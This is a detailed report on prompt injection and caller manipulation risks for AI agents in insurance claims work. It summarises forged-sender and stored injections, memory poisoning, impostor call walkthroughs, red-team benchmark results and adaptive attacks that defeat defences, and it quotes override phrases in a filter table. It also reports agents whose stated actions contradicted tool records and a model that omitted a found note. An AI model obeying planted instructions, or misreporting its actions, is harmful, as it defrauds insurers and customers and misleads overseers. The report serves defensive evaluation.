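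Choi and colleagues then tried 108 such attacks on a GPT-5.2 agent doing simulated office, banking and travel tasks, and 49.1% succeeded. Of 935 conventional attacks that tried to give the same agent instructions, 0.2% succeeded. The 0.2% figure comes from an existing set of attacks, so it is a poor guide to how often an attacker who adapts to the defences would succeed. Even so, the contrast shows that training the model to ignore outsiders' instructions did not stop it from treating a forged sender as real. A filter designed to spot injected instructions flagged none of the 108 attacks.

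Adding an unpredictable code to each field name, so that an attacker cannot imitate a genuine field, cut the attack success rate to 28.7%. Most of the attacks that still worked added a fake item to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as an extra transaction in a history it was adding up. An agent that totals the earlier payments on a claim would be vulnerable to the same attack. The strictest defence in the study tracks where each value came from and blocks unsafe uses. It stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% with no added defence.

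The same technique can forge the record of what the agent has already done. Choi and colleagues tested it on three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, which can review a proposed change to a program and add it to the project. Their description of the change imitated the agent's own request to read the new code, followed by a harmless result. All three agents took the review as done and accepted the real code, which was malicious. The agents did ask the user to confirm, but they based the explanation they displayed on the forged review. In a claims file, a surveyor's report could imitate the result of a coverage check, and the agent might then skip the real check.

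Someone chatting with an agent can attempt prompt injection without a document. *From Recon to Free Flights* (Amit, 2026) describes an attack on a fictional AI travel agent that may issue a ticket only after a successful payment. The attacker first asks what the agent does before confirming a booking, and the answers gradually reveal its rules, tool names and payment record format. The attacker then places a fake payment result in the conversation, and the model treats it as part of the history.

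The travel agent is invented, so the example explains a mechanism but gives no success rate. The agent is vulnerable because the model checks for the payment by looking back through the conversation, which the customer helped to write. If the booking system looked up the transaction number in the payment records, it would find no such payment.

### Text that waits in the file

In a stored injection, text saved during one task affects an agent during a later one. In the bunq test, for example, the instruction stayed in the transaction history until the customer asked a question. ForcedLeak, a 2025 attack on Salesforce's customer-service agents, began with text an outsider entered in a public web form.

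Suppose a policyholder writes "approve this claim" in the loss description on day 1. The agent that takes first reports has no payment tool, so a test of that agent alone would find no harm. Without having to be fooled, it copies the description into a claim note. On day 20, a different agent that can issue payments opens the claim and reads the note.

The text can also gain credibility as it passes through the system. If the first agent summarizes the description, the note lists the insurer's agent as its author, and a rule that gives internal notes more weight than incoming letters would favour the attacker. Software that transcribes a caller's words into a note creates the same problem. Guidewire advises developers to wrap retrieved notes and earlier conversation turns in the same markers as uploaded files, and to treat all of them as untrusted.

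Some agents also have a memory, which stores facts or preferences that the software adds to the context of later tasks. A hostile claim note affects only one claim, but a false memory that a certain contractor's estimates need no checking could affect every claim involving that contractor, long after the insurer has closed the original one. Kumar's *PromptSpy*, a simulation of email agents that pass information to one another, proposes memory poisoning as future work but does not measure it. According to Walsh, Microsoft has already found 31 companies planting text in the memory of AI assistants.

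Stored text is also harder to remove than a single email. By the time someone finds it, the insurer may have the original attachment, the extracted text, a summary based on it, an entry in a search index and an entry in the agent's memory. Deleting the attachment leaves the other four. To find them, the insurer needs a record of what its software derived from each text, and few insurers would think to build one in advance.

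### How often attackers do this

In April 2026 Google published the broadest measurement, a search of Common Crawl, which archives 2 to 3 billion public web pages each month. The researchers first looked for phrases common in known injections. Early attempts had mostly turned up articles and research papers about prompt injection that quote the same phrases, so Google's Gemini model then classified each passage as belonging on its page or out of place, and people reviewed the results.

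Much of what remained was fairly mild. Some pages contained pranks, such as instructions to change an assistant's tone. Others asked AI systems to recommend the site's business, add context to summaries or stay away. Google found a small number of attempts to steal data and some that would delete a user's files, but most of these looked like experiments by individual site owners. It did not find significant use by attackers of the more advanced methods from published research.

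Detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google published no counts, so the increase could be from 100 pages to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. The search would also miss unusual wording, and it excluded most social media. Above all, it didn't cover email or submitted documents, which make up most of what a claims agent reads.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* reports that Forcepoint searched the web and found ten injections. One told AI systems to credit a named consultant and recommend his services. Another, which Forcepoint considered ready for use, supplied a payment link, a fixed sum of $5,000 and the steps for completing the transaction. Finding such a page shows that someone attempted an attack but doesn't show whether any agent paid.

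The evidence on email is thinner and more recent. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported on 7 October that the security firm Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. A few weeks earlier, Wilson had told ReversingLabs that criminals were discussing and selling tools for such attacks, but that he had seen no evidence of routine, large-scale use by email. In May, Darktrace, which sells email security and had little reason to understate the danger, put the number of confirmed victims at only a handful in *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (2026).

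Job applications are probably a closer comparison for claims files than web pages or phishing emails, because applicants submit their own documents and gain if the software favours them. Walsh cites a finding that about 1% of 196,682 résumés contained hidden injections. The rate may not carry over to insurance, because an applicant risks losing one job, while a claimant who hides an instruction in an estimate creates evidence of attempted fraud. But the finding shows that people with no particular skill in computer security will try this when they expect software to read what they send.

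No confirmed case of prompt injection against an insurer appears to be public as of early October 2026. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because a failed attempt causes no loss to report and a successful one may leave only an ordinary-looking payment. An investigator who later opened the contractor's PDF would see only the same clean page the handler saw, unless the insurer had also kept the text its software sent to the model.

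## Callers who instruct the agent

A caller who gives the agent malicious instructions hears its answer within seconds and can adjust what they say next, while a contractor who plants an instruction in an estimate has to wait for an agent to read it. The caller also doesn't need to hide the instruction, because the agent's job is to listen to callers and do much of what they ask.

### From the caller's voice to the model

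Many voice agents run three models in a row. Speech recognition turns the caller's words into text, a language model decides what to say and which tools to call, and speech synthesis reads the reply aloud. *VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) calls this a cascade and compares it with speech-to-speech systems, which centre on a single model that takes in and produces sound. A speech-to-speech system can reply faster and keeps information that a transcript may lose, such as tone of voice, but the parts of a cascade are often easier to control or replace.

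A cascade transcribes everything the caller says and adds the text to the context as the user's turn, alongside the insurer's instructions and any tool responses. Transcription errors are included, so a misheard digit could open another customer's policy. A speech-to-speech model works directly from the audio, so an insurer that wants text to filter or keep needs a separate transcript, which may differ from what the model acted on. In both designs the reply goes straight to the caller, so it could disclose any record the model has read.

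### A user the agent serves but cannot trust

Many defences trust the user's words, which on a claims line fails to protect the policyholder when the caller is an impostor. If the impostor asks for a new payee, a defence that blocks only what the user didn't request will let the change through.

A caller who reports a second leak or corrects a phone number is giving the agent its task, so the insurer can't solve prompt injection by callers by treating everything they say as data. The agent has to accept the caller's account of what they want and still check whether they are entitled to it.

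The checks an agent needs depend on who is calling. Verifying identity is enough to stop an impostor, but a genuine customer may want someone else's record. The policyholder with the burst pipe, for example, could honestly pass every identity check and then ask about the neighbour's cover. The agent therefore also has to check whether the caller is allowed to see the record. *FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) summarises this distinction as "authentication is not authorization".

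A genuine customer asking about their own claim may want a better outcome than the policy allows. The agent is dealing with the right person and the right record, but it has to apply the insurer's rules to a story that may be false or incomplete.

*Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025), a benchmark of 100 scripts for customers seeking benefits they aren't due, classes all such attempts as direct prompt injection, which is a broader definition than the one used so far. Under the narrower definition, a caller who claims to be a supervisor and orders the agent to skip a check is attempting an injection, while one who says a pipe burst overnight, when it had dripped for months, is giving false evidence. This distinction matters in the tests below, which include both.

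### One call about the burst pipe

Suppose an impostor calls about the $18,400 claim before the insurer has paid it. The caller knows the policyholder's name and address, as anyone who had worked at the house would.

| What the caller does | What the agent does | What it takes on the caller's word |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the policyholder's name and address | Searches customers and finds the claim | The caller is the person named |
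| Gives a wrong date of birth, then a right one | Says which detail was wrong, then accepts the correction | Whoever knows the answer is the customer |
| Asks how the claim is going | Reads out the estimate and the contractor's name | The caller's identity, again |
| Says the email address on file no longer works | Sends a confirmation to a new one | The new address belongs to the policyholder |
| Asks for direct payment to the contractor and reads out an account number | Changes the payee | The policyholder agreed, and the account is the contractor's |
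| Says a handler approved the claim last week | Sets the status to approved and pays $18,400 | The approval happened |
| Hangs up | Writes a note that the verified policyholder asked for direct payment | All of the above, now in the insurer's own file |

A real policyholder might make any of these requests, and none includes an instruction to ignore the agent's rules. The insurer could have checked several of these points without asking the caller. The claim file would show whether a handler had approved the payment, and a message to the old email address might have reached the real policyholder. Ordinary code could require both checks before any payment.

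Which rows matter depends on the caller. The real policyholder could make the same call, tell the truth about everything except the handler's approval, and still get a payment that nobody had authorised.

### Getting past the identity check

*Aegis* (Li, Chen and Wei, 2026) tested voice agents in three simulated businesses: a bank call centre, an IT help desk and a logistics dispatcher. An attacking program built on GPT-4o held conversations of up to ten turns with each agent, adapting to the replies and playing characters such as an impatient customer or a confused elderly person. The tests covered five attack goals and seven models from OpenAI, Google and the Qwen family, all from 2025 or earlier.

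Authentication bypass meant getting protected information or triggering protected actions without passing the identity check. Privacy leakage meant extracting personal or internal data, and privilege escalation meant obtaining something the caller wasn't entitled to, such as a higher credit limit. Data poisoning meant putting false information into the records or the conversation so that it affected later answers. Resource abuse mostly meant getting the agent to chat about unrelated subjects.

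Li and colleagues ran each attack under two arrangements, one where the model could read the customer records directly and one where it could only send queries to an intermediate layer and see the results. The ranges below run from the most resistant model to the least.

| Attack | Success with direct access | Success with queries only |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication bypass | 9.2–18.0% | 0% |
| Privacy leakage | 13.6–27.8% | 0% |
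| Privilege escalation | 6.4–27.8% | 3.2–14.8% |
| Data poisoning | 3.6–18.8% | 7.2–15.2% |
| Resource abuse | 36.8–71.8% | 44.8–71.2% |

The zeros have a plausible explanation. A model that reads the whole record has the correct security answer in its context, and a caller may persuade it to reveal that answer or accept one that is nearly right. If the model only passes the caller's answer to other software and gets back whether the answer matched, it has much less to reveal.

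Restricting access was less effective against attacks that use actions the agent is allowed to take. Privilege escalation fell for every model but persisted, and data poisoning rose for five of the seven. The paper doesn't establish why. For an insurer, data poisoning resembles the note in the last row of the call.

The figures need some caution. According to the paper, each model was tested in 50 conversations per goal, and zero successes in 50 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%. But several of the published rates, such as 10.4%, are impossible with 50 attempts, so the actual number of attempts is unclear. The leakage test also counted any disclosure of personal details, even if they were the caller's own. The bank agent was instructed never to refuse to help, which probably made some attacks easier.

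Li and colleagues also had three people make the attacks against agents with direct access. With every model, these people got past authentication more often than the program did, succeeding in 13.6% to 22.0% of attempts. Three people are too few to represent fraudsters, but the result suggests that automated tests may understate what a practised human caller can do.

Meyer and colleagues tested newer systems in July 2026 and checked the agents' tool calls as well as what they said. Simulated callers made 3,300 calls to 11 voice systems acting as a bank's card-service agent. Before disclosing or changing anything, the agent had to match the last four digits of a card, a name, and either an address or a phone number.

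The agents handled direct attacks well. They passed 32 of 33 calls with a spoken prompt injection, and the remaining call produced no verdict. They also passed all 33 calls from someone claiming a branch manager's authority to skip verification. They did much worse at withholding information about the verification check. They passed only 13 of 33 calls when the caller tried to find out which detail was wrong, and 11 of 33 when the caller tried to get the agent to reveal a name or address.

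If the agent tells a caller which detail was wrong, an impostor learns that the others were right. If the insurer's software doesn't count failures across calls, the impostor can then hang up, look up the correct detail and try again with an agent that has no record of the first attempt. An insurer that tested only whether its agent refused to act would not notice that the refusal gave away this information.

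Meyer and colleagues work for Veris AI, which runs the platform they used for the tests, and a single language model judged the calls. But they also had tool records to check, an advantage over Li and colleagues, who judged transcripts alone. In at least 27 failed calls, the tool records didn't support what the agent said it had done or what it said about the state of the account. An insurer therefore can't rely on recordings to establish what the agent on its claims line did.

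### Customers who want more than the policy allows

IBM researchers tested a different kind of caller, one who plans how to get a personal benefit. In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) built an attacker called CRAFT from several cooperating language models. One finds the rules that block the request, others plan a false premise and list true facts to leave out, and another conducts the conversation in text. For example, to cancel a ticket that the airline's rules make non-cancellable, the attacker might claim to have bought insurance and avoid mentioning the fare class.

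With GPT-4o as both attacker and agent, CRAFT succeeded in 70.0% of attempts on 20 airline tasks. A simulated customer who made the same forbidden requests without a plan succeeded in 42.5%. Direct prompt injection, which tried to override the agent's instructions, succeeded in 47.5%, and a well-known jailbreak succeeded in 35.0%. Lying to the agent in a way tailored to the task was therefore more effective than telling it to ignore its rules. With four attempts at each task, CRAFT succeeded at least once on 85% of the tasks.

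The agent did much better in an online shop, where the researchers added a rule that it must authenticate customers before sensitive actions and gave it a tool for doing so. GPT-4o broke that rule in 2.5% of attempts, though the weakest model, Qwen2.5, broke it in 31.7%. The agent probably did better in the shop because the shop's rule required one definite step, while the airline's rules depended on facts that the customer could misstate. Coverage questions are more like the airline's rules. For example, whether a policy pays for water damage can depend on how long the pipe had been leaking, and the caller is often the only witness.

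Nakash and colleagues also tried telling the agents that policy takes priority over the user, and repeating the rules before each reply. Reminders limited to the relevant rules worked best, but an attacker given four attempts still succeeded on more than 80% of tasks on average against them.

These models are now old, and CRAFT could read the agent's rules. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in a simulated shop with 33 tools. Its attacker sees neither the rules nor the tools and has to learn from the agent's replies. The average failure rate across six models was 39%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, at 28%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's was 36%.

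An agent fails this test if it takes a forbidden action, or if it doesn't provide something the rules allow when the simulated customer asks for it after the attack. The figures are therefore upper limits on how often the agents took a forbidden action. Counting both kinds of failure makes sense for an insurer, since an agent that becomes suspicious and then refuses a valid claim has also failed.

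In a second test, the customer made an unrelated, legitimate request, such as naming someone to collect an order, and began the attack after the agent had dealt with it. The average failure rate rose to 56%, and Claude Opus 4.8's rose to 42%. Conversation length alone doesn't seem to explain the increase, because attacks of similar length without the opening request didn't produce it. Repeating the full rules just before the attack didn't help two of the models. On a claims line, an impostor could ask for the office's opening hours before trying to change the payee.

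In the first test, two published defences that check each proposed change before it takes effect lowered the average failure rate from 39% to about 30%. One of them uses ordinary code, which enforces only the rules written into it and can miss a violation that shows up only in the conversation.

Pai and Xian's FraudBench comes closest to insurance, because it gives the agent a bank's customer database and 698 internal policy documents. Four models safely handled between 49.5% and 64.5% of 107 text-based fraud attempts. The strongest model's score fell from 64.5% to 51.0% when it had to find the relevant policy document itself. An insurer whose agent searches a large library of policy wordings should expect similar difficulty.

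The agents again coped better with instructions than with lies. Together, the four models passed 27 of 36 tests in which records or messages contained instructions aimed at them, but only 16 of 36 in which customers made dispute or reimbursement claims that their own accounts contradicted. Some of the hardest cases depended on what had happened earlier. For example, a correct recovery code is normally acceptable, but not from a caller who has just guessed a nearly correct one. No model passed more than nine of the 17 tests with such chained attacks.

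These early results come from one run per task. The tests included no honest customers, so they don't show how many valid requests the agents would refuse. A language model judged the transcripts, and an agent could fail for giving the wrong reason when it passed a case to a person, even if the fraud didn't succeed. The pattern still agrees with the IBM results and the simulated bank calls. An insurer that tests its phone agent only with commands to ignore its rules will probably overestimate the agent's safety.

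### Manipulated audio

A caller could also play a recording altered so that a model responds to an instruction while a person hears nothing unusual. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) reports average success rates of 79% to 96% against 13 audio models, using alterations disguised as natural echo. Meyer and colleagues note that this attack assumes access to the model's internals and tampers with the audio, whereas their own callers only spoke.

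Hiding instructions in altered audio does little for a caller when no person is listening to the call. In a cascade, the language model receives only the words that speech recognition produces, and the caller could have spoken those words. A speech-to-speech model may be more exposed, because a sound tuned to that model might work where speech fails. Altered audio may also be a greater risk in recordings that claimants submit as evidence, since a handler might play one, hear nothing wrong and pass it to an agent.

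Altered audio is harder to deliver over a telephone line, which compresses speech, loses some of it and usually carries a narrower range of frequencies than a studio recording. *Practical Attacks on Voice Spoofing Countermeasures* (2021) explains that compression can erase small alterations, but designs its alterations to survive by imitating features of human speech that compression keeps. *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (2026) builds the alterations into the compressed form of the sound, so compression tends to preserve them.

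The most direct telephone evidence comes from *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (2019), which found that altered speech sent over a real mobile network could still fool speech recognition and voice identification. The attack was meant to help speakers avoid surveillance, so it shows that a caller can make a system mistranscribe speech, which is easier than making it transcribe a chosen command. It also gives insurers a reason not to accept a matching voice as sufficient proof of identity.

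The evidence for attacks by spoken persuasion is therefore much stronger than the evidence for attacks by manipulated audio, but little of it comes from real telephone lines either. IBM's tests, FraudBench and TACT-Bench used text, and Meyer and colleagues' simulated calls used higher-quality audio than an ordinary phone call. A bad line weakens a persuasive story less than a finely altered recording, because the story only needs its words to be intelligible.

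### Human call handlers

Deceiving an insurer's staff can also expose records in bulk. On 16 July 2025, an attacker got into a cloud-based customer system that another company ran for Allianz Life, Allianz's American life insurer. The attacker used "a social engineering technique" to obtain personal data on most of Allianz Life's 1.4 million customers, as well as on financial professionals and some employees, according to the company's statement in Fortune (2025). Allianz Life discovered the breach the next day, according to its filing with Maine's attorney general (Carrier Management, 2025).

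The statement doesn't describe the deception or indicate whether it involved a phone call. It also omits the number of failed attempts, so readers can't calculate a success rate to compare with the agents' rates. None of the tests above put human handlers through the same calls, so an insurer can't tell whether replacing its call-centre staff with an agent would make impostors more or less successful.

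The breach does show how much the harm from a deception depends on what the deceived party can access. Infosecurity Magazine's *Third-Party Breach Impacts Majority of Allianz Life US Customers* reports that the company said it had found no evidence that the attacker entered its own network or its policy administration system. Someone who deceived the agent in the water-damage example could get both the records and the money.

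A human handler may remember a suspicious caller and warn a colleague. An agent can't carry information from one call to another unless the software connects them. But the insurer can correct the agent once for all its calls, instead of retraining handlers one by one.

Breaches like this one can also make later impersonation easier, because stolen personal details often include the answers that call centres use to verify customers. A caller who has those answers can pass the identity check without tricking the agent into skipping it. Restricting the agent to database queries wouldn't help, because the answers would match.

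## How well models can be taught to treat content as data

An insurer can try to make the model read a contractor's estimate without obeying any instructions in it. It can tell the model to ignore such instructions, search incoming text for known attack phrases, screen the text with a second model, or choose a model trained to resist these attacks. Each method can lower the attack success rate, but none guarantees protection, because instructions and data still reach the model in one sequence. The size of the reduction depends heavily on how hard the attacker tries.

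### Delimiters and standing instructions

The simplest method appears in Guidewire's published sample code for a claim summary agent. The code places each document between opening and closing delimiters, with a label such as "demand letter" or "medical report". The agent's standing instructions tell the model to treat everything between the delimiters as untrusted data from third parties. The model must never obey a command found there, even one presented as coming from the system, but should summarize the text and flag it as a possible injection. A lawyer's demand for payment should therefore still appear in the summary.

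A document could contain its own copy of the closing marker, and the model might then treat the rest of the document as the insurer's words. The sample first removes any copy that uses the marker's exact name, but it would leave a near copy in place, and Choi and colleagues found that models often accept imperfect forgeries.

Guidewire also adds its own instructions on its servers, where neither a customer's developer nor an attacker can switch them off. According to Guidewire's *Securing Agents on the Merlin Platform*, the platform forwards the insurer's instructions to the model without checking that they are consistent with Guidewire's. A careless line telling the agent to follow the broker's directions would conflict with Guidewire's instructions.

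### Filters for known phrases

The sample also searches each document for five patterns that its developers associate with injection, but four of them match sentences that people write to insurers every day.

| Phrase the filter looks for | Ordinary sentence that also matches |
|---|---|
| "you are now" | You are now in breach of your duty to settle. |
| "disregard the previous" | Please disregard the previous estimate. |
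| "new instructions" or "new system" | We have new instructions from our client. |
| "reveal prompt" | The records reveal prompt notice of the loss. |

After a deadline passes, a lawyer may legitimately write "you are now in breach". An attacker might also write "you are now" to give the agent a new role, and a pattern that matches only those three words cannot distinguish the two.

When a document matches, the sample sets a flag and logs that it has "detected and neutralized" an injection. It still sends the document to the model, with only copies of the marker removed. This is the right outcome for the lawyer's letter, but it also lets a real injection through. Nothing else in the sample uses the flag, including the rule for human approval, which depends only on the recommended action and the estimated cost of the claim. An insurer that copied the code would have log entries for protection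 that never happened. Blocking every match would prevent this but delay letters that contain legal deadlines.

A fixed list also misses rewordings, because it contains only the English phrases its writers thought of. An attacker can ask for the same thing in other words or another language. Bunq's filters, for example, caught a crude instruction but missed a careful one. Guidewire's sample code is meant to undo disguised spellings before it searches, and a comment in it gives two that it should catch. The code as printed would miss both, because it replaces characters it doesn't recognise with spaces, which splits the word. An insurer should test a filter like this on known examples before relying on it.

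Guidewire warns that filters for violent or otherwise harmful content, at their general settings, also block legitimate claims material, which often describes accidents and injuries.

### Detector models

A detector is a separate model, usually a small one, trained on examples of ordinary text and known injections. It scores incoming text before the agent reads it, or checks the agent's output afterwards. It can catch some rewordings that a list of exact phrases would miss. The insurer chooses the score at which the detector blocks a document. A stricter setting catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate documents, such as lawyers' letters.

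Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose an insurer receives 100,000 documents a month, of which 100 contain injections, and its detector catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would flag 90 documents with injections and 999 clean ones, so staff would find no injection in about 11 of every 12 flagged documents they checked.

A research method called MELON detects injections from the agent's behaviour instead of the material's wording, so it needs no list of suspicious phrases. It runs the agent once on the real task and again with a harmless request to summarize the same material. If both runs produce the same tool call, something in the material probably caused it. The second run roughly doubles the model's work.

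### Training

Developers can also train the model to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the developer's standing instructions rank above the user's, and the user's rank above anything a tool returns. Training uses examples where these sources conflict, so that the model learns to follow the higher-ranking one.

StruQ, an academic method, reserves special markers for instructions and data and removes those markers from incoming text. Some of its training examples pair data containing a planted instruction with an answer that ignores it. SecAlign trains the model on two answers to the same input, teaching it to prefer the one that does the real task over the one that obeys the planted instruction. Both methods require access to the model's internals, so an insurer that uses a model through a vendor's service can only choose among models that others have trained.

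Training a model to disregard instructions may also teach it to leave things out. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, its published account of how it tested the model, describes two cases in simulated tests where earlier versions of the model misreported search results or failed to mention a note they had found. Anthropic thinks its measures against prompt injection probably caused this. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens, but an insurer should check that its summaries still include details such as a demand from a neighbour's lawyer, since leaving the demand out could cost as much as obeying it.

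### Tests by attackers who adapt

The strongest evidence against these methods is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), the study Willison summarised, by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations. It tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, which beat most of them more than 90% of the time. The original papers for most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Two of the 12 mainly target jailbreaks, and the other ten include examples of most of the methods above.

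| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Delimiters | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the task after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Training | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Training, a successor to SecAlign | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detectors | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
| MELON | Compares two runs | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the method |

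On a fixed set of known attacks, by contrast, the success rate was as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and 2% against MetaSecAlign. An insurer who saw only those figures would have thought each defense nearly solved the problem. Combining several detectors didn't stop the adaptive attacks either.

More than 500 people also competed online to beat the defences. On a subset of the tests, the automated attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants as a group succeeded every time.

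Unlike a dishonest contractor, these attackers had plenty of computing power and saw the detectors' scores after each attempt. A contractor learns only whether the insurer paid. But a contractor could practise on a detector that anyone can download, or on the commercial model the insurer uses, and send the estimate only once the attack worked. The attackers in the StruQ test also had an easier goal than most frauds require, since they only had to make the model produce a fixed phrase.

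Nasr and colleagues didn't test an instruction hierarchy on its own. Narisetty and colleagues cite another study in which existing attacks scored 0.68 and 0.75 out of 1, without adaptation, against GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model trained to follow such a hierarchy. The same study's adaptive attacks scored 0.88 against SecAlign on one benchmark but 0.46 on another, so the training made some tasks harder to attack.

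Training could work better if new attacks were generated throughout the process. Nasr and colleagues point to research on image recognition, where this method produced real gains after training against a fixed set of attacks had failed. Those gains applied only to the kinds of attack used in training, and the possible wordings of a letter are much harder to cover than small changes to a picture.

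### What happens when attackers try again

Gray Swan, a firm that tests AI models for weaknesses, measured how often prompt injection succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the rate was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. In the chart that Willison describes, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did worse, at 12.6%, 58.2% and 87.8%. Gray Swan tested indirect injection both alone and together with direct injection and jailbreaks, so these may not be the rates for injection through documents.

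Narisetty and colleagues attribute the Opus 4.5 figures to a coding test, but Anthropic's card gives much lower rates for coding. When the model reasons at length before acting, the rates are 0.3% with one attempt and 10.0% with 200.

If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − 0.047)<sup>*n*</sup>, or 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The real figures are lower because some cases are harder to attack than others. Attacks on the easy cases succeed within the first few attempts, and most later attempts target the cases where attacks rarely or never succeed.

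This is enough to explain the gap. If no attempt ever succeeds in 37% of the cases, and each attempt on the other 63% has a 7.5% chance of success, the average success rate for a single attempt is still 4.7%.

| Attempts | Reported | If all cases were alike | If 37% never gave way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.0% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

The last column fits closely, but other mixtures would fit too, because there are two adjustable numbers and only three results to match. The fit also doesn't show that 37% of an insurer's agent tasks are safe. The resistant cases withstood a set of existing attacks, which Gray Swan selected from a competition because they had worked on several models. Anthropic expects determined attackers with time to work on specific weaknesses to do better.

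The figures for ten and 100 attempts are the relevant ones for a single persistent attacker. A claimant can send ten emails and attachments about a burst pipe without anyone finding it odd, and ten attempts have a 33.6% chance of success, much higher than the chance with a single forged estimate.

An insurer that receives injections from many people also needs to know how many will succeed in total. If 1,000 documents a year contained attacks as strong as Gray Swan's, each with a 4.7% chance of success, the insurer should expect 47 successes. That average holds even if the attempts aren't independent, but the successes could then cluster, so the insurer might have almost none for months and then dozens after one wording starts to circulate. Most claimants would write weaker attacks than the competition's experts, so 47 is probably too high for them.

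### What changed in 2026

The best models have become much more resistant to prompt injection. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes attack success rates for Claude Opus 5 of 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% within 15. The rates for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5% on the same test. At 0.2%, the 1,000 hostile documents would produce two successful attacks instead of 47.

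That comparison with 2025 is only rough, because the test changed and the results are for different numbers of attempts (15 and 100). TechFeed, a Japanese technology digest, reports that Anthropic, Gray Swan and British and American government institutes built a new benchmark with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks after Claude models came close to perfect scores on the old one.

The differences between developers are larger than the improvement from one Claude model to the next. On the new benchmark, prompt injections succeeded within 15 attempts in 16.5% of cases against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was ten times that for Opus 5 and barely below the 20.8% for GPT-5.5. An insurer's choice of model can therefore matter more than any delimiter it adds.

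Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions, so an insurer shouldn't assume that an upgrade is safer in every respect.

The available figures for OpenAI's newest generation are for GPT-6 Sol, not its flagship, GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI rates GPT-6 Sol 99.99% robust against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. If the second figure is the share of attempts that fail, about one in 35 succeeds. That figure comes from a different test than Opus 5's, so it can't be used to tell whether GPT-6 Sol is better or worse than Opus 5.

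Results also depend on how the agent works. In February, VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When the model used a graphical interface, reading the screen and clicking as a person would, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Clicking through screens may be the only way for an agent to use an insurer's old claims system. An insurer that builds a data connection instead avoids the type of access where models have been weakest.

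Even results for the same type of work are hard to compare over time. VentureBeat later reported that 7.03% of single attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, although Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.6. Gray Swan's Shade, the software used for the attacks, keeps improving, so a higher rate may reflect better attacks rather than a weaker model.

Cheaper models may be less resistant to prompt injection. Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, costs 90% less than its predecessor for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, which makes it attractive for reading long claim files. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's best models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. On a separate Gray Swan benchmark, it did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, mostly on tasks that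 used graphical interfaces.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios when Opus 5 ran in Anthropic's own software. An insurer that builds its own agent on Opus 5 doesn't automatically get that software. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* claims that attacks succeeded against frontier models from every provider in long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor sells AI security, so it has a reason to emphasise such results, but these tasks are closer to an insurer's work than most coding tests are.

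These benchmarks also measure only attacks that try to give the model instructions, so a good score doesn't show how the model handles a forged sender or a caller who lies about how long a pipe had been leaking.

### Why insurers should still use these methods

Most attackers will not be as skilled as Nasr and colleagues. The injections that Google found on the web were mostly crude, and a filter or detector can stop many attacks of that kind. Nasr and colleagues call detectors limited but useful, because they are easy to add and block unsophisticated attempts.

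Better safeguards can also make a stronger attacker much less successful. When Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each browser environment, improved safeguards around Opus 4.5 cut the success rate from 8.0% to 1.4%. Earlier safeguards had cut it only to 7.6%, so an insurer can't judge a product just by whether it has a detector.

The results were less consistent when the models operated a computer. With 200 attempts and without lengthy reasoning, safeguards halved the attacks' success rate against Opus 4.5, from 28.6% to 14.3%, but the rate against the older Sonnet 4.5 rose from 85.7% to 92.9%. All four figures are consistent with a test of 14 cases. If so, the rise may be a single case, and the safeguards probably made no difference to Sonnet 4.5.

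Defences that work on the text add little overhead. Delimiters add a few words to each document, and a phrase filter needs no extra call to a model. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences and found that the text-based ones were efficient but gave no robust guarantee. With some defences that control its actions, an agent needs up to three times the resources of an undefended one.

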